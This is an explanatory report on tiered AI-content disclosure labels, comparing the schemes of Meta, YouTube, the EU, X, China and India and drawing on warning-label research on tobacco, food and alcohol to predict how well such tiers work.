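# Tiered AI Disclosures: What Research on Warning Labels Predicts

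## What is a tiered disclosure, and how is a label judged to work?

An AI disclosure tells people that artificial intelligence made or altered what they are seeing, reading or hearing. The simplest kind is a binary flag, such as a "made with AI" tag, which is either present or absent. A tiered disclosure has several levels, called tiers, each with its own label or display. Tiers may differ in wording, size, position or how much they interrupt the viewer, and some platforms and laws already use them. Research on AI labels is only a few years old, so many predictions about tiers rely on older research on labels for cigarettes, food, drink and industrial hazards.

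Suppose a short AI-made video shows a mayor announcing that the city's tap water is unsafe to drink. The mayor never made the announcement, so the video is a deepfake, meaning AI-made or AI-altered media that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear genuine. A platform could disclose this in a line of the video's description, which many viewers never open. It could place an "AI-generated" tag on the picture. Or it could use an interruptive warning, such as a full-screen notice that viewers must dismiss before the video plays. All three disclose the same fact, but they differ in prominence, meaning how likely a viewer is to see them, given their size, contrast, position, duration and whether they interrupt. Still, someone who has seen all three will probably take the full-screen notice as a sign of something more serious than a line in the description, though it is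 harder to say in what respect.

### What a tier can grade

A tier can indicate how much AI was used, how likely or serious any harm is, or how certain the labeller is that AI was used at all.

AI involvement comes in degrees. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), a paper on European labelling rules, lists beauty filters, AI-generated captions, extended backgrounds and face-swaps as borderline cases that need finer categories than "real" and "fake". In *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, Germani and Spitale (2026) object that a visible "AI-generated" label reduces mixed human and machine work to a misleading binary and doesn't indicate whether the content is true.

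How much AI was used to make something doesn't show how harmful it is. David Rand, who studies misinformation at MIT, pointed out in an MIT Sloan article that much AI-made content misleads nobody and that people also produce a lot of misleading content without AI.

Certainty is a property of the labeller, which may be a platform, an uploader or a detection program. Labels can be wrong because detectors make mistakes and uploaders can lie. Viewers would struggle to correct these errors. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) found no evidence that participants could reliably tell AI-generated faces from human-made ones by looking.

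Some invented cases show how far these quantities can come apart.

| Case | AI involvement | Potential harm | Labeller's certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cartoon that its maker generated entirely with AI, and declared | Total | Very low | High |
| A real speech in which someone used AI to change "will" to "won't" | One word | High | High, if the original recording survives |
| A clip of unknown origin that a detector marks as a possible fake | Unknown | Possibly high | Low |

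If the tiers are based on AI involvement, the cartoon gets the strongest label and the doctored speech one of the weakest. If they are based on harm, the order reverses. If they are based on certainty, the suspected fake gets the faintest label, perhaps just when viewers have the most reason to be careful. A single scale cannot rank all these cases correctly by all three measures, and a viewer who sees only that one label is bigger than another cannot tell which measure the platform used.

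Researchers usually sort AI labels by wording. A process label describes how the content was made, as in "AI-generated" or "digitally altered". A harm label describes what the content may do, as in "may mislead". Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds in *Labeling AI-generated media online* and argued that they serve different purposes. Process labels cover both harmless and harmful material, and labellers may want to inform viewers without discouraging them from sharing. Harm labels are meant to reduce the influence of a smaller set of misleading items. Neither kind shows how certain the labeller is unless it includes a qualifier such as "suspected".

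*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* argues for replacing process labels with harm labels, because no conclusive evidence shows that AI-generated content is more harmful than other content. But a harm label requires somebody to judge what is misleading, which is often a more contentious question than which software produced the content. Viewers also do not separate the two messages. Participants in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues reported, on average, that every label helped them at least somewhat to decide whether the content was true, even when the label mentioned only AI. Viewers may therefore read a tier as a statement about harm when the platform intended it as one about process.

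### From notice to action

Whatever a tier stands for, the viewer has to notice and understand the label. The standard account of how people process warnings is the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP, which the psychologist Michael Wogalter and colleagues developed for safety warnings. In this model, a source sends a warning through a channel to a receiver. Mayhorn and Wogalter, in *Preface to the Special Issue*, list the stages within the receiver: switching attention to the warning, maintaining that attention, comprehension and memory, beliefs and attitudes, motivation, and behaviour. In *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*, Conzola and Wogalter (2001) treated every stage as a point where processing of a workplace warning can stop.

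For a label to work, people must notice it, understand it, believe it and act on it. Viewers of the mayor's video must look away from the mayor long enough to read the tag, understand that the tag means the announcement never happened, believe it, and then act on it, for instance by not forwarding the clip.

Whether people notice a label depends heavily on its design and setting. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) recommends large bold print, strong contrast, colour, borders and symbols, and placement close to the hazard in time and space. It cites a study in which 98% of participants noticed a warning fixed to the file cabinet they were working with. A small banner under a picture is easier to miss. Some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants admitted missing it at first glance, although they had only one post to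 look at. People would presumably miss it more often in a crowded feed.

Making a label more prominent does little to help people understand it. An older tiered scheme, recommended by American safety standards, uses the signal words DANGER, WARNING, CAUTION and NOTICE. According to Wogalter and colleagues, studies have shown with few exceptions that people connect DANGER with the greatest hazard and NOTICE with the least, but they distinguish less clearly between WARNING and CAUTION. Readers may therefore perceive closer to three tiers than four.

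The same guidelines explain why the step to action is difficult for AI labels in particular. A complete warning has a signal word, a description of the hazard, a statement of the consequences and an instruction for avoiding them. A tag reading "AI-generated" states no consequences and gives no instruction, so a viewer could notice, understand and believe it and still not know what to do differently.

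Losses at each step multiply. Suppose that 60% of viewers notice a label, 70% of those understand it, and 30% of those who understand it act on it. The share of all viewers who act is then

0.60 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.126, or about 13%.

These illustrative figures show the limits of making a label more prominent. If every viewer noticed the label, the share would rise to 21%, and a larger display would add nothing more. Doubling the proportion who act once they understand the label would raise the share to 25%. The calculation assumes that the later rates stay fixed when an earlier one changes. They may not, since people who notice a label only because it fills the screen could be the least inclined to heed it.

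Since April 2022, large restaurants, cafes and pubs in England have had to show calories at the point of choice. In *Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling and energy*, Polden, Jones and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,578 customers leaving food outlets before and after the change. Afterwards, 31.8% reported noticing the calorie information, and 22% of those reported using it. That is 209 of 3,270 customers, or about 6%, compared with about 2% beforehand. The calories customers bought did not fall significantly, but a fall would have been hard to detect with so few people using the labels. If the additional users, roughly 4% of customers, had each cut 200 kilocalories from a meal, the average would have dropped by only 8 kilocalories, well within the survey's margin of error.

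Warnings do not always work through every link in the chain, though the chain is useful for finding weak points. Brewer, Parada and colleagues (2019) found in *Understanding Why Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Quit Attempts* that pictorial warnings led more smokers to try to quit while changing almost none of their measured beliefs or attitudes. The pictures drew attention, caused unpleasant feelings, started conversations and kept smokers thinking about the harms. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies), sets out a related model, the message impact framework, which places reactions to a warning between attention and belief. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI labels. Most smokers already know that smoking is dangerous, so a picture can prompt them to try to quit without telling them anything new. A viewer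 of the mayor's video does not know the basic fact, so belief probably matters more there.

### What researchers measure

Researchers can test a label at any point in the chain. They can measure whether people recall the label, understand it or believe the content, what people intend to do, and what they actually buy or share. Wogalter and colleagues consider behaviour in real settings the ideal measure, but it is often too expensive or risky to study, so researchers use stated intentions instead.

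The choice of measure matters because a label can do well on one and badly on another. After the English law took effect, customers underestimated the calories in their meals by less than before, but they bought just as many calories. In Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, but its effect on stated willingness to share the post was close to zero. That is a good result for a platform that wants only to inform, but a poor one for a platform trying to stop a false rumour about tap water from spreading.

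Comparing such results requires a common unit, and the usual one is Cohen's d:

d = (average in one group − average in the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. For example, *The effectiveness of alcohol label information for increasing knowledge and awareness*, a review, describes a survey in which people rated their attention to a standard alcohol label at 5.0 and to a larger, coloured one at 5.4, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 1.2. Dividing the difference of 0.4 by a standard deviation of about 1.25 gives a d of about 0.32, if we treat the ratings as coming from separate groups.

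By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these benchmarks arbitrary and notes that an intervention that reliably reduced suicides with a d of 0.1 would have large consequences. Lakens also describes a more intuitive way to read d, as the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. That chance is 50% when there is no effect. For normally distributed scores, it is about 56% at a d of 0.2 and about 71% at a d of 0.8.

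Grummon and Hall (2020), in *Sugary drink warnings*, pooled 23 experiments with 16,241 participants. Their results show how much a warning's apparent success depends on which outcome is measured. A minus sign means the warning reduced that outcome.

| Outcome | Cohen's d | Experiments pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a label | 0.83 | 2 |
| Thinking about health effects | 0.65 | 4 |
| Rating the drink as healthy | −0.22 | 9 |
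| Hypothetical purchases | −0.32 | 6 |
| Real purchases | −0.17 | 4 |

The effect on noticing is almost five times the effect on real purchases, and the effect on hypothetical purchases is nearly twice the effect on real ones. These ratios are rough because each row draws on a different set of experiments. They are still a reason for caution about any AI label supported only by evidence that people saw it or said they would share less.

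To show that tiers work, researchers must also compare one tier with another and find that people respond differently, and in the intended direction. Most of the sugary-drink experiments compared a warning with no label, which can show only that the warning has an effect. If a mild label and a severe one lower belief by the same amount, the scheme works like a single label that is either present or absent.

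### How study design limits the answer

In an online experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to see different labels. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in their answers can reasonably count as an effect of the label. But every experiment that Grummon and Hall reviewed exposed people to warnings in a single session, and none took place in an actual shop. Researchers cannot measure habituation, the fall in response to a warning that people see repeatedly, in one session.

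A field trial also assigns people at random, but it tests the label in ordinary life. Brewer and colleagues assigned 2,149 adult smokers to carry either a text or a pictorial warning on their own cigarette packs for four weeks. Such trials are slow and expensive, and for AI labels they generally need a platform's cooperation.

A before-and-after study follows people through a real policy change without random assignment, so it can't fully separate the label's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in the same period. Polden and colleagues collected their first round of data shortly after England lifted its pandemic restrictions, and they state that their design cannot establish cause. A comparison group reduces the problem. *Assessing the impact of a mandatory calorie labelling policy* found that the share of people in England who noticed nutrition information rose from 16.0%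 in 2020 to 25.8% in 2022, but noticing also rose in places without a calorie labelling law, and England's increase was 4.8 percentage points greater than theirs.

Kalbus, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England's calorie labelling*, compared England with Scotland and Wales. They excluded large chains in Scotland and Wales because some chains had put calories on their menus throughout Britain. They found no evidence that the law changed the calories people bought. But their estimate of the immediate change ranged from a fall of 471 kilocalories per person per week to a rise of 280, against an average of about 2,350 before the law, so even this better-controlled study does not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

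## Which AI disclosure schemes have tiers, and what do the tiers stand for?

Meta, YouTube, the European Union and China all have AI disclosures with more than one level, and X is testing labels that explain how a poster used AI. The levels stand for different things. Meta's upper labels mark media that could seriously deceive the public, the EU's icons show roughly how much of the content AI made, and China's labels show how strong the platform's evidence of AI use is. YouTube used to make some labels more prominent based on a video's topic, and now does so based on how realistic the video looks. India has a single label, and its government proposed a rule on the label's size but later dropped it.

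| Scheme | Labels or levels | What decides the level | Who applies it | What it grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | AI Info; High Risk; High Risk AI | Risk of deceiving the public on an important matter | Software or uploader for AI Info; in-house teams for the other two | Potential harm, with AI use noted separately |
| YouTube, 2024 to May 2026 | In the expanded description; also on the video | Sensitivity of the topic | Mainly the uploader | Potential harm, judged by topic |
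| YouTube, since May 2026 | In the expanded description; on or below the player | Photorealism and extent of alteration | Uploader or software | How easily the video could pass for real |
| EU icons | AI; AI Modified; AI Generated | Whether AI changed existing work or made all of it | The person or organisation that used the AI | AI involvement |
| X (test) | Notes on whether and how AI was used | No ranking reported | Software | Kind of AI involvement |
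| China | Suspected; possible; confirmed | Type of evidence | Platform | Certainty |
| India | One label | Nothing | Uploader, platform or AI service | Nothing |

### Meta's High Risk labels

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has three labels for AI-made or altered media. The most detailed public account of them comes from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions on individual posts. In *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label*, the Board recommended that Meta itself describe the labels and their criteria.

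Meta's software adds the ordinary label, AI Info, to images whose files contain standard markers left by AI tools, and to posts whose uploaders declare that they used AI. When the Board examined the system, the software could find these markers only in still images. A video or sound recording got the label only if its uploader declared the AI use or Meta's policy staff stepped in.

A High Risk label requires a particularly high risk that the post will seriously mislead people about an important public matter, and reliable signs that someone created or altered the post digitally. A High Risk AI label also requires reliable signs that the creation or alteration involved AI. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply either label, after a human review, in a process Meta calls escalation.

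Meta's three labels represent two levels of harm, although their names, read in order, could be mistaken for three levels with High Risk AI at the top. The upper level has an AI and a non-AI version, and both use the same test for harm.

The Board's first case on this point involved manipulation without AI. After the arrest of former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025, a Facebook user reshared footage of a protest in Serbia to which somebody had added captions and chants of "Duterte" to make it look like a rally in the Netherlands. The original post had about 100,000 views. Meta put it in a queue for fact-checkers, who never reached it, and temporarily showed it lower in the feeds of users outside the United States. The Board agreed the post could stay up but found that it needed a High Risk label. The footage was real, and adding sound and captions doesn't require AI, so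 a scheme that checks only for AI could easily have missed the deception.

The second case involved an AI-generated video of ruined buildings. A Facebook page posing as a news source posted it on 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, with text presenting it as live footage from the Israeli city of Haifa. The page had 161,000 followers, and the video got more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it nine times in total, but Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review. The Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave the video up without a High Risk AI label (*Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*).

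The video had no label, not even AI Info. The page that uploaded it pretended to report news, so it was unlikely to declare the AI use, and it did not. Nobody had escalated the video either. Meta's policy teams looked at it only after the Board chose the case, and by then they thought too much time had passed for a label to be relevant. Yet weeks later, Oversight Board researchers found several versions still circulating on Meta's platforms, all unlabelled.

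Applying a harm label takes judgement, and Meta leaves that to a small group of specialists. This probably keeps the labels off many posts that don't deserve them, but a false video can do most of its damage before anyone considers labelling it. The Board told Meta to build routes from its automated systems and ordinary reviewers to the High Risk labels, so that it could apply them far more often. If Meta does this, it will have to accept more mistakes in the tier where they matter most to the people who post.

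Apart from their wording, the High Risk labels add a pop-up that users may see when they try to reshare a labelled post. Its message depends on whether the post involved AI. People who only watch the video never see it. At the time of the Haifa decision, the labels did not automatically reduce a post's reach, and some Board members argued that a label without reduced reach was not enough for deceptive war footage.

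Meta goes further than labelling when misinformation is likely to contribute directly to imminent violence or physical harm, and removes it. The Board agreed that the Haifa video did not meet that threshold. The High Risk labels therefore apply to the worst of what Meta allows to stay. Removal seems to be more common than labelling across large platforms. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* examined about 153 million statements that platforms submitted to an EU database between September 2023 and April 2026 to explain moderation decisions on synthetic media. Platforms reported removing content in about 130 million statements, showing it to fewer people in 19 million and labelling it in only 1.4 million. These are counts of statements rather than posts, and platforms may have acted for reasons other than the content being synthetic.

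### YouTube's move from topic to realism

In 2024 YouTube began to require creators to disclose AI-made or altered content that a viewer could easily mistake for a real person, place, scene or event. YouTube explained in *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* that most of these videos would get a label in the expanded description, which viewers see only if they open it. Videos on sensitive topics such as health, news, elections or finance would also get a more prominent label on the video itself.

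YouTube used a video's topic as a rough stand-in for potential harm. This worked for the mayor's announcement about the tap water, which would have had a label on the picture because it is both news and a health matter. But a realistic, harmless AI scene in a video about pensions would have had the same prominent label, because pensions are finance. A fabricated clip of a real building on fire might not have counted as sensitive, even though it is one of YouTube's examples of what creators must disclose.

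YouTube changed its rule for prominent AI labels in May 2026. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, all photorealistic content that AI has generated or meaningfully altered now gets a prominent label. On Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, the label appears over the video. On longer videos, it appears directly below the player, above the description. For content that is unrealistic, animated or only slightly altered, the disclosure appears in the expanded description.

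Viewers can now see a label on realistic fakes about any subject without opening anything. YouTube no longer has to decide which topics are sensitive, and creators can more easily predict which label they will get. The new rule also does fairly well on two of the invented cases from the previous section. The cartoon gets the faint label even though it was made entirely with AI. The speech in which someone changed "will" to "won't" gets the prominent label because the edit, though small, alters what the speaker appears to have said.

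In exchange, viewers lost the signal that a video's subject called for extra care. YouTube's help page for creators, *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, gives as examples an AI-generated surfer in a travel advertisement for Maui and a fabricated scene of hospital workers turning away the sick. Both belong in the same tier under the new rule. Labels on longer videos about sensitive topics may also have become less prominent. They used to appear on the picture, but the May announcement puts them underneath, where full-screen viewers would not see them. The help page still mentions that a label may appear in the player for photorealistic content, so practice may vary.

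A video is photorealistic if people could mistake it for a real recording, which is not quite any of the three quantities that a tier can grade. A deepfake has to be photorealistic to deceive people, but a harmless clip can be photorealistic too. YouTube's scheme therefore separates videos that might deceive people from videos that almost certainly won't, and it doesn't distinguish among those that might.

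YouTube's AI label looks the same whether it rests on the creator's declaration, data in the file or a detector's estimate, so it doesn't show viewers how certain YouTube is that AI was used. Since May 2026, YouTube's software has added the label when it detects significant photorealistic AI use that the creator has not declared. Creators who think the software is wrong can usually remove the label by changing their declaration to "No". They can't if they made the video with YouTube's own AI tools, if a human reviewer applied the label, or if the file carries C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of the file's origin and edits.

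YouTube's lowest level, below the faint label, requires no disclosure and includes some substantial uses of AI. Creators need not declare beauty filters, AI-written scripts, a clone of their own voice used for dubbing, or an AI-generated backdrop that makes a parked car seem to move. An unlabeled video may therefore contain a good deal of AI work even when its creator has followed every rule.

### The EU's icons for generated and modified content

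Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires people and organisations that use an AI system ("deployers") to disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The tiers come from a voluntary code of practice that helps deployers comply, not from the Act, and they changed considerably as the code developed.

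The first draft of the EU's Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling separated AI-generated from AI-assisted content. The second draft, published in March 2026, removed this distinction as part of an effort to simplify the commitments (European Commission, *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026). The final code, published in June, makes a similar distinction through three optional icons: a basic one with the letters "AI", one that adds "GENERATED" and one that adds "MODIFIED" (European Commission, 2026).

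The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* explains when to use each of three icons. The "generated" icon is for content that AI made entirely, with no human editorial control apart from prompting. The "modified" icon is for human-made content that somebody partly changed with AI, turning it into a deepfake or text that needs disclosure. The basic icon is for any content in which AI was involved, or for deployers who want to add their own words, such as "voices generated with", in front of the icon.

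These definitions leave a gap. Suppose a film-maker generates twenty realistic clips, cuts them together and records a narration. The film isn't fully generated, because a person edited and narrated it. "Modified" also fits badly, because the film didn't begin as human-made work that AI then changed. That seems to leave only the basic icon, which doesn't indicate how much AI was used. The three icons therefore represent at most two degrees of AI use, and a viewer who took them as low, medium and high would misread the basic one.

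Even the step from "modified" to "generated" is a poor guide to harm. The Commission's examples of modified content include an authentic photograph in which someone has swapped a face for a politician's and a photograph of an empty flat that someone has furnished with AI. Both get the same icon, though the first could damage a career. Fully AI-composed music, meanwhile, gets the "generated" icon. The icons are process labels, consistent with the code's stated aim of informing people about artificial origin and not about whether the content is trustworthy.

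The code also encourages deployers to add a second layer that viewers could open to learn what AI changed, such as a face. This would help with the doctored speech, where viewers need to know which word is false rather than how much of the recording AI changed. But it would help only people who open it, and a task force has yet to work out how it should function.

The placement rules create another kind of tier. For ordinary deepfakes, viewers must be able to recognise the icon immediately, without clicking anything or paying sustained attention. The icon should be part of the content or appear on top of it, for instance in the top right corner. In videos, it must appear at the start and after interruptions such as ad breaks, and at regular intervals where possible. Audio deepfakes must open with a spoken disclaimer.

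The rules are looser for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, where the disclosure may go beside the frame, in the credits or in an exhibition leaflet, as long as people can notice it by the time they first see the work. The prominence of an EU icon therefore depends partly on whether the audience already expects something made up, unlike its wording, which depends on how AI was used. The prominence rule resembles YouTube's and probably matches potential harm more closely than the wording does. The code sets no minimum size for the icon.

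### How the Commission tested the icons

The choice of three icons rests partly on a user test that the Commission ran in several EU countries. According to the summary in the code's annex, the test measured how authentic people thought the content was, whether they noticed, recognised and understood the icon, and how far they trusted it. All the designs were easy to notice, but those with a text label such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clearer, and respondents said that explicit words made the nature of the content less ambiguous. On its page about the icons, the Commission makes the stronger claim that the basic icon performed better on every measure when it had a text label.

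Two letters and a word plausibly inform people better than two letters alone, and in the C-HIP model the word should help most at the comprehension stage. The summary gives no sample size or effect sizes, though the Commission promised in the code to publish the methods and findings separately. The reported comparison is also between an icon with words and an icon without them, so it does not show that people understand "generated" differently from "modified", or that seeing either word changes how they treat the content.

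### Who has to apply the European labels

Article 50 places the duty to disclose on deployers, meaning whoever used the AI, and this limits which content viewers will see labelled. Garina (2026) reports in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that under the Commission's draft guidelines, platforms that only host other people's content are generally not deployers. The Act also exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, although the draft guidelines suggested that their public deepfakes on matters of public interest may still need disclosure. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission.

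Platforms come under a different law, the Digital Services Act. It lists prominent markings on deceptive generated or manipulated media among the measures that the largest platforms can take against risks to society. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is an expectation, not a direct obligation, and that neither the law nor its public guidance specifies what a label should look like. The law covers manipulated media whatever the technique, so it could apply to the video of the fake Duterte rally even if nobody used AI, whereas Article 50 would apply only if AI had played a part.

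One deepfake could therefore carry an EU icon that its maker added, a YouTube label under the player and, if someone reposted it on Facebook, an AI Info label. The three labels would mean different things. The code encourages platforms to offer the EU icon or an equivalent in their upload tools, which would reduce the number of designs, but it does not require YouTube or Meta to abandon their own criteria for how prominently to display a label.

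### X's test of more detailed labels

X was late to adopt AI labels. A briefing for the British parliament in January 2026 described it as having no specific AI labelling beyond Community Notes, the corrections that users write under other people's posts. Rijsbosch and colleagues, who cite the briefing, audited X later that year and found that it was applying some labels automatically, as were Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. All four platforms left many deepfakes unlabelled.

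In November 2026, X's head of brand safety, Michael O'Herlihy, presented examples of a more detailed AI label at an advertising industry event in New York. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the new labels will show whether and how a post involved AI, and give more information on why X's software flagged it. X hopes creators will dispute wrong labels in more detail and that it can use their replies to train the system.

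This is closer to the EU's second layer than to a set of ranked tiers. Viewers who read that AI altered the voice in a clip know what to doubt, but the label doesn't rank the clip as more or less serious than one with an altered background. Viewers could also get some idea of how strong the evidence is if X shows the reason for the flag to them and not only to the creator. X has so far presented examples of a test, and Hutchinson reports no results from users.

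### China's labels for confirmed, possible and suspected AI content

China has the clearest example of tiers that stand for degrees of certainty. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require platforms to check the files users upload and word the label according to what they find.

If a file's metadata, the hidden information stored with it, identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform must tell the public that it is. If the metadata has no such mark but the uploader declares that the content is AI-generated, the platform must label it as possibly AI-generated. With neither a mark nor a declaration, a platform that detects other traces of AI generation can treat the content as suspected AI and must label it as such.

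A user's admission of using AI puts content only in the middle tier, even though it would seem to settle the matter, because the platform cannot verify it, whereas an AI service normally writes the metadata itself. The tiers therefore reflect how strong the platform's evidence is, not how likely the content is to be AI-generated. Someone who wants to deceive can remove the metadata, declare nothing and get at most a "suspected" label, while an honest user of a compliant AI tool gets the firmest one. Still, China's scheme is the only one of these with a label for uncertain cases, such as the clip of unknown origin in the previous section.

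All three labels must be prominent, so they differ in their wording, and viewers have to tell "may be" from "suspected". American readers have trouble separating WARNING from CAUTION, and these two Chinese phrases look at least as close in meaning. Viewers could even read the labels in the reverse order, because "suspected" hints at wrongdoing in a way that a plain statement of AI origin does not, though only a test with Chinese users could show whether they do.

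### Size rules in China and India

China also regulates label size. GB 45438-2025, the national standard that accompanies the Measures, requires the text of a visible label on an image or video to be at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side. In India, draft amendments to the Information Technology Rules in October 2025 would have required a much larger label, covering at least 10% of the visual area, or, for audio, a notice during the first 10% of the recording. The final amendments of February 2026 dropped the percentages and require a prominent label without fixing its size.

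The two percentages sound similar but measure different things. On a vertical phone video of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, the Chinese minimum gives characters 54 pixels high. Six square characters of that height would cover

6 × 54 × 54 = 17,496 pixels, or about 0.8% of the picture.

The Indian draft would have required about twelve times the area, or 207,360 pixels, which is equal to a strip 192 pixels high across the full width of the screen.

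Neither size rule varied with risk. The Indian draft would have put the same strip on the cartoon and the mayor's video. It would have covered a tenth of even a harmless picture so that viewers would not miss the label on a dangerous one. The draft's replacement allows platforms to use larger labels for more serious cases but does not require them to.

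## What do larger, pictorial and better-placed health warnings change?

India's draft rule assumed that people heed a larger label more. Tobacco researchers have tested that assumption for decades, along with the effects of adding a picture or moving the warning to a better spot on the pack. Each change tends to draw more attention to the warning. The effects on what people know are weaker, and only some trials have found that people smoke, drink or buy less. Researchers have often changed size, pictures and position together, so few studies show what each does alone.

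### Size

*Health warning messages on tobacco products* (Hammond, 2011) reviewed 94 studies. Smokers seldom noticed or remembered the small text warnings on the side of American packs. From 2003, European rules required text warnings to cover at least 30% of the front of a pack and 40% of the back. British smokers then noticed the warnings far more, thought about their health more often and knew more about the risks. In a Canadian experiment, enlarging pictorial warnings from 50% of the pack's main surfaces to 75%, 90% and 100% increased their impact on both adult and young smokers.

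Hammond also reports that people often equate the size of a warning with the size of the risk. That would help a scheme whose tiers indicate harm, because viewers would read a larger label roughly as the platform intended. But if the tiers indicate how much AI was used, viewers might think the harmless, fully AI-generated cartoon is the most dangerous item in their feed.

Much of the evidence in Hammond's review is people's own accounts of how warnings affected them. More than 40% of Canadian smokers, for example, said the pictorial warnings had motivated them to quit. Only one study in the review tracked smoking across a whole population. It found that Canada's large pictorial warnings reduced the number of cigarettes people smoked each day but had no discernible effect on the number of smokers. Hammond objects that the study covered only the first six months, when relatively few packs carried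 the new warnings.

Making warnings larger may also stop helping at some point. Before their trial of warnings for small cigars, Goldstein, Jarman and colleagues compared two label sizes in a short experiment (*Little Cigar and Cigarillo Graphic Health Warnings and Quitting Behaviors*, 2025). A label covering 30% of the pack performed as well as one covering 50%, so they used the smaller one.

Size seems to matter most when a label has to compete with its surroundings. *Standardised packs and larger health warnings*, an eye-tracking study in Colombia, measured how often people looked at the warning rather than the rest of the pack. Warnings covering 30% of the pack did better on plain packs than on branded ones, by 12 to 14 looks. With warnings covering 70%, the gap shrank to fewer than 4 looks and was no longer statistically significant. A social media feed is at least as busy as a branded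 cigarette pack, so a small AI tag probably loses a lot of attention to whatever surrounds it.

Results for alcohol are similar. According to *Consumers' Attitudes and Preferences Towards Ingredients List, Nutrition Information and Health Warning*, a 2026 review of alcohol labels, red warnings and warnings 50% larger than usual attracted more attention.

### Pictures in short experiments

The meta-analysis *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* pooled 37 studies with 33,613 participants. Compared with text alone, pictures attracted more attention (d = 0.79), provoked more fear, disgust and similar feelings (0.54) and raised intentions to quit (0.54). But they did not help participants remember the warning's words (−0.03) or make them think harm from smoking was more likely (0.02). They also made people more irritated at being told what to do (0.50).

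Adding a picture therefore greatly increased attention and emotion but had almost no effect on two measures of what people learned. The lack of learning matters less for smokers, who mostly know the risks already, than it would for people who see an AI label.

All but one of the 37 studies consisted of a single viewing session, and none put the warnings on smokers' own packs. Many of the averages rest on a handful of results. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, a review of 30 meta-analyses, excluded this meta-analysis because its only outcome with more than ten results was negative emotion, which is not a measure of persuasion. Not all researchers accept that pictures strengthen intentions to quit. Romer, Peters and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Desire versus Efficacy in Smokers' Paradoxical Reactions to Pictorial Health Warnings* that pictorial warnings provoke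 unpleasant feelings and thoughts of quitting but do not appear to change those intentions.

In the meta-analysis, people who saw both kinds of warning rated the pictorial one as far more motivating than the text one (d = 1.37), but the gap was much smaller when separate groups each saw only one kind (d = 0.51). This difference matters for tiers. The text warning may have served as a reference point that made the picture seem stronger, or seeing both may have drawn attention to the one obvious difference between them.

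For cigarettes, the smaller figure is probably more realistic, because packs in any one country usually carry either text or pictures. A feed with tiered AI labels would mix the tiers, so its users would be more like the people who saw both warnings. They might notice the difference between tiers more readily than an experiment with separate groups would suggest. But these figures are only ratings of how motivating a warning seems, and people can rate one label as stronger without acting on it.

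### Pictures on smokers' own packs

Two later American trials followed smokers in their daily lives and reached different results. They are *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) and *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021).

| | Brewer and colleagues | Strong and colleagues |
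|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina | 357 daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit |
| Length | 4 weeks | 3 months |
| Packs compared | Text warning on the side; picture and text on the top half of the front and back | Usual branded pack; blank pack with the usual text warning; pack with an Australian graphic warning |
| Quit attempts of a day or more | 34% with text, 40% with pictures | Not a main outcome |
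| Not smoking at the end | 3.8% with text, 5.7% with pictures (past 7 days) | 4.7% with usual packs, 5.5% with graphic packs (past 30 days) |
| Change in daily smoking | Not a main outcome | Down 2.0 cigarettes with usual packs, 2.2 with graphic packs |

In the trial by Brewer and colleagues, smokers brought in their cigarettes each week and staff stuck the warnings on the packs. The difference of six percentage points in quit attempts amounts to about one extra attempt for every 17 smokers, a modest effect on each person that becomes large across a country. The pictures' effect on intentions to quit was 0.17 points on a four-point scale with a standard deviation of about 1.1. That is a d of roughly 0.15, much smaller than the 0.54 in the meta-analysis of short experiments.

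The trial cannot show how much of the effect came from the pictures, because the pictorial warnings were also larger, had different wording and appeared on the front and back instead of the side. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge that the combination may explain the result. For AI labels, the equivalent would be roughly comparing a line in a video's description with a striking notice over the video itself.

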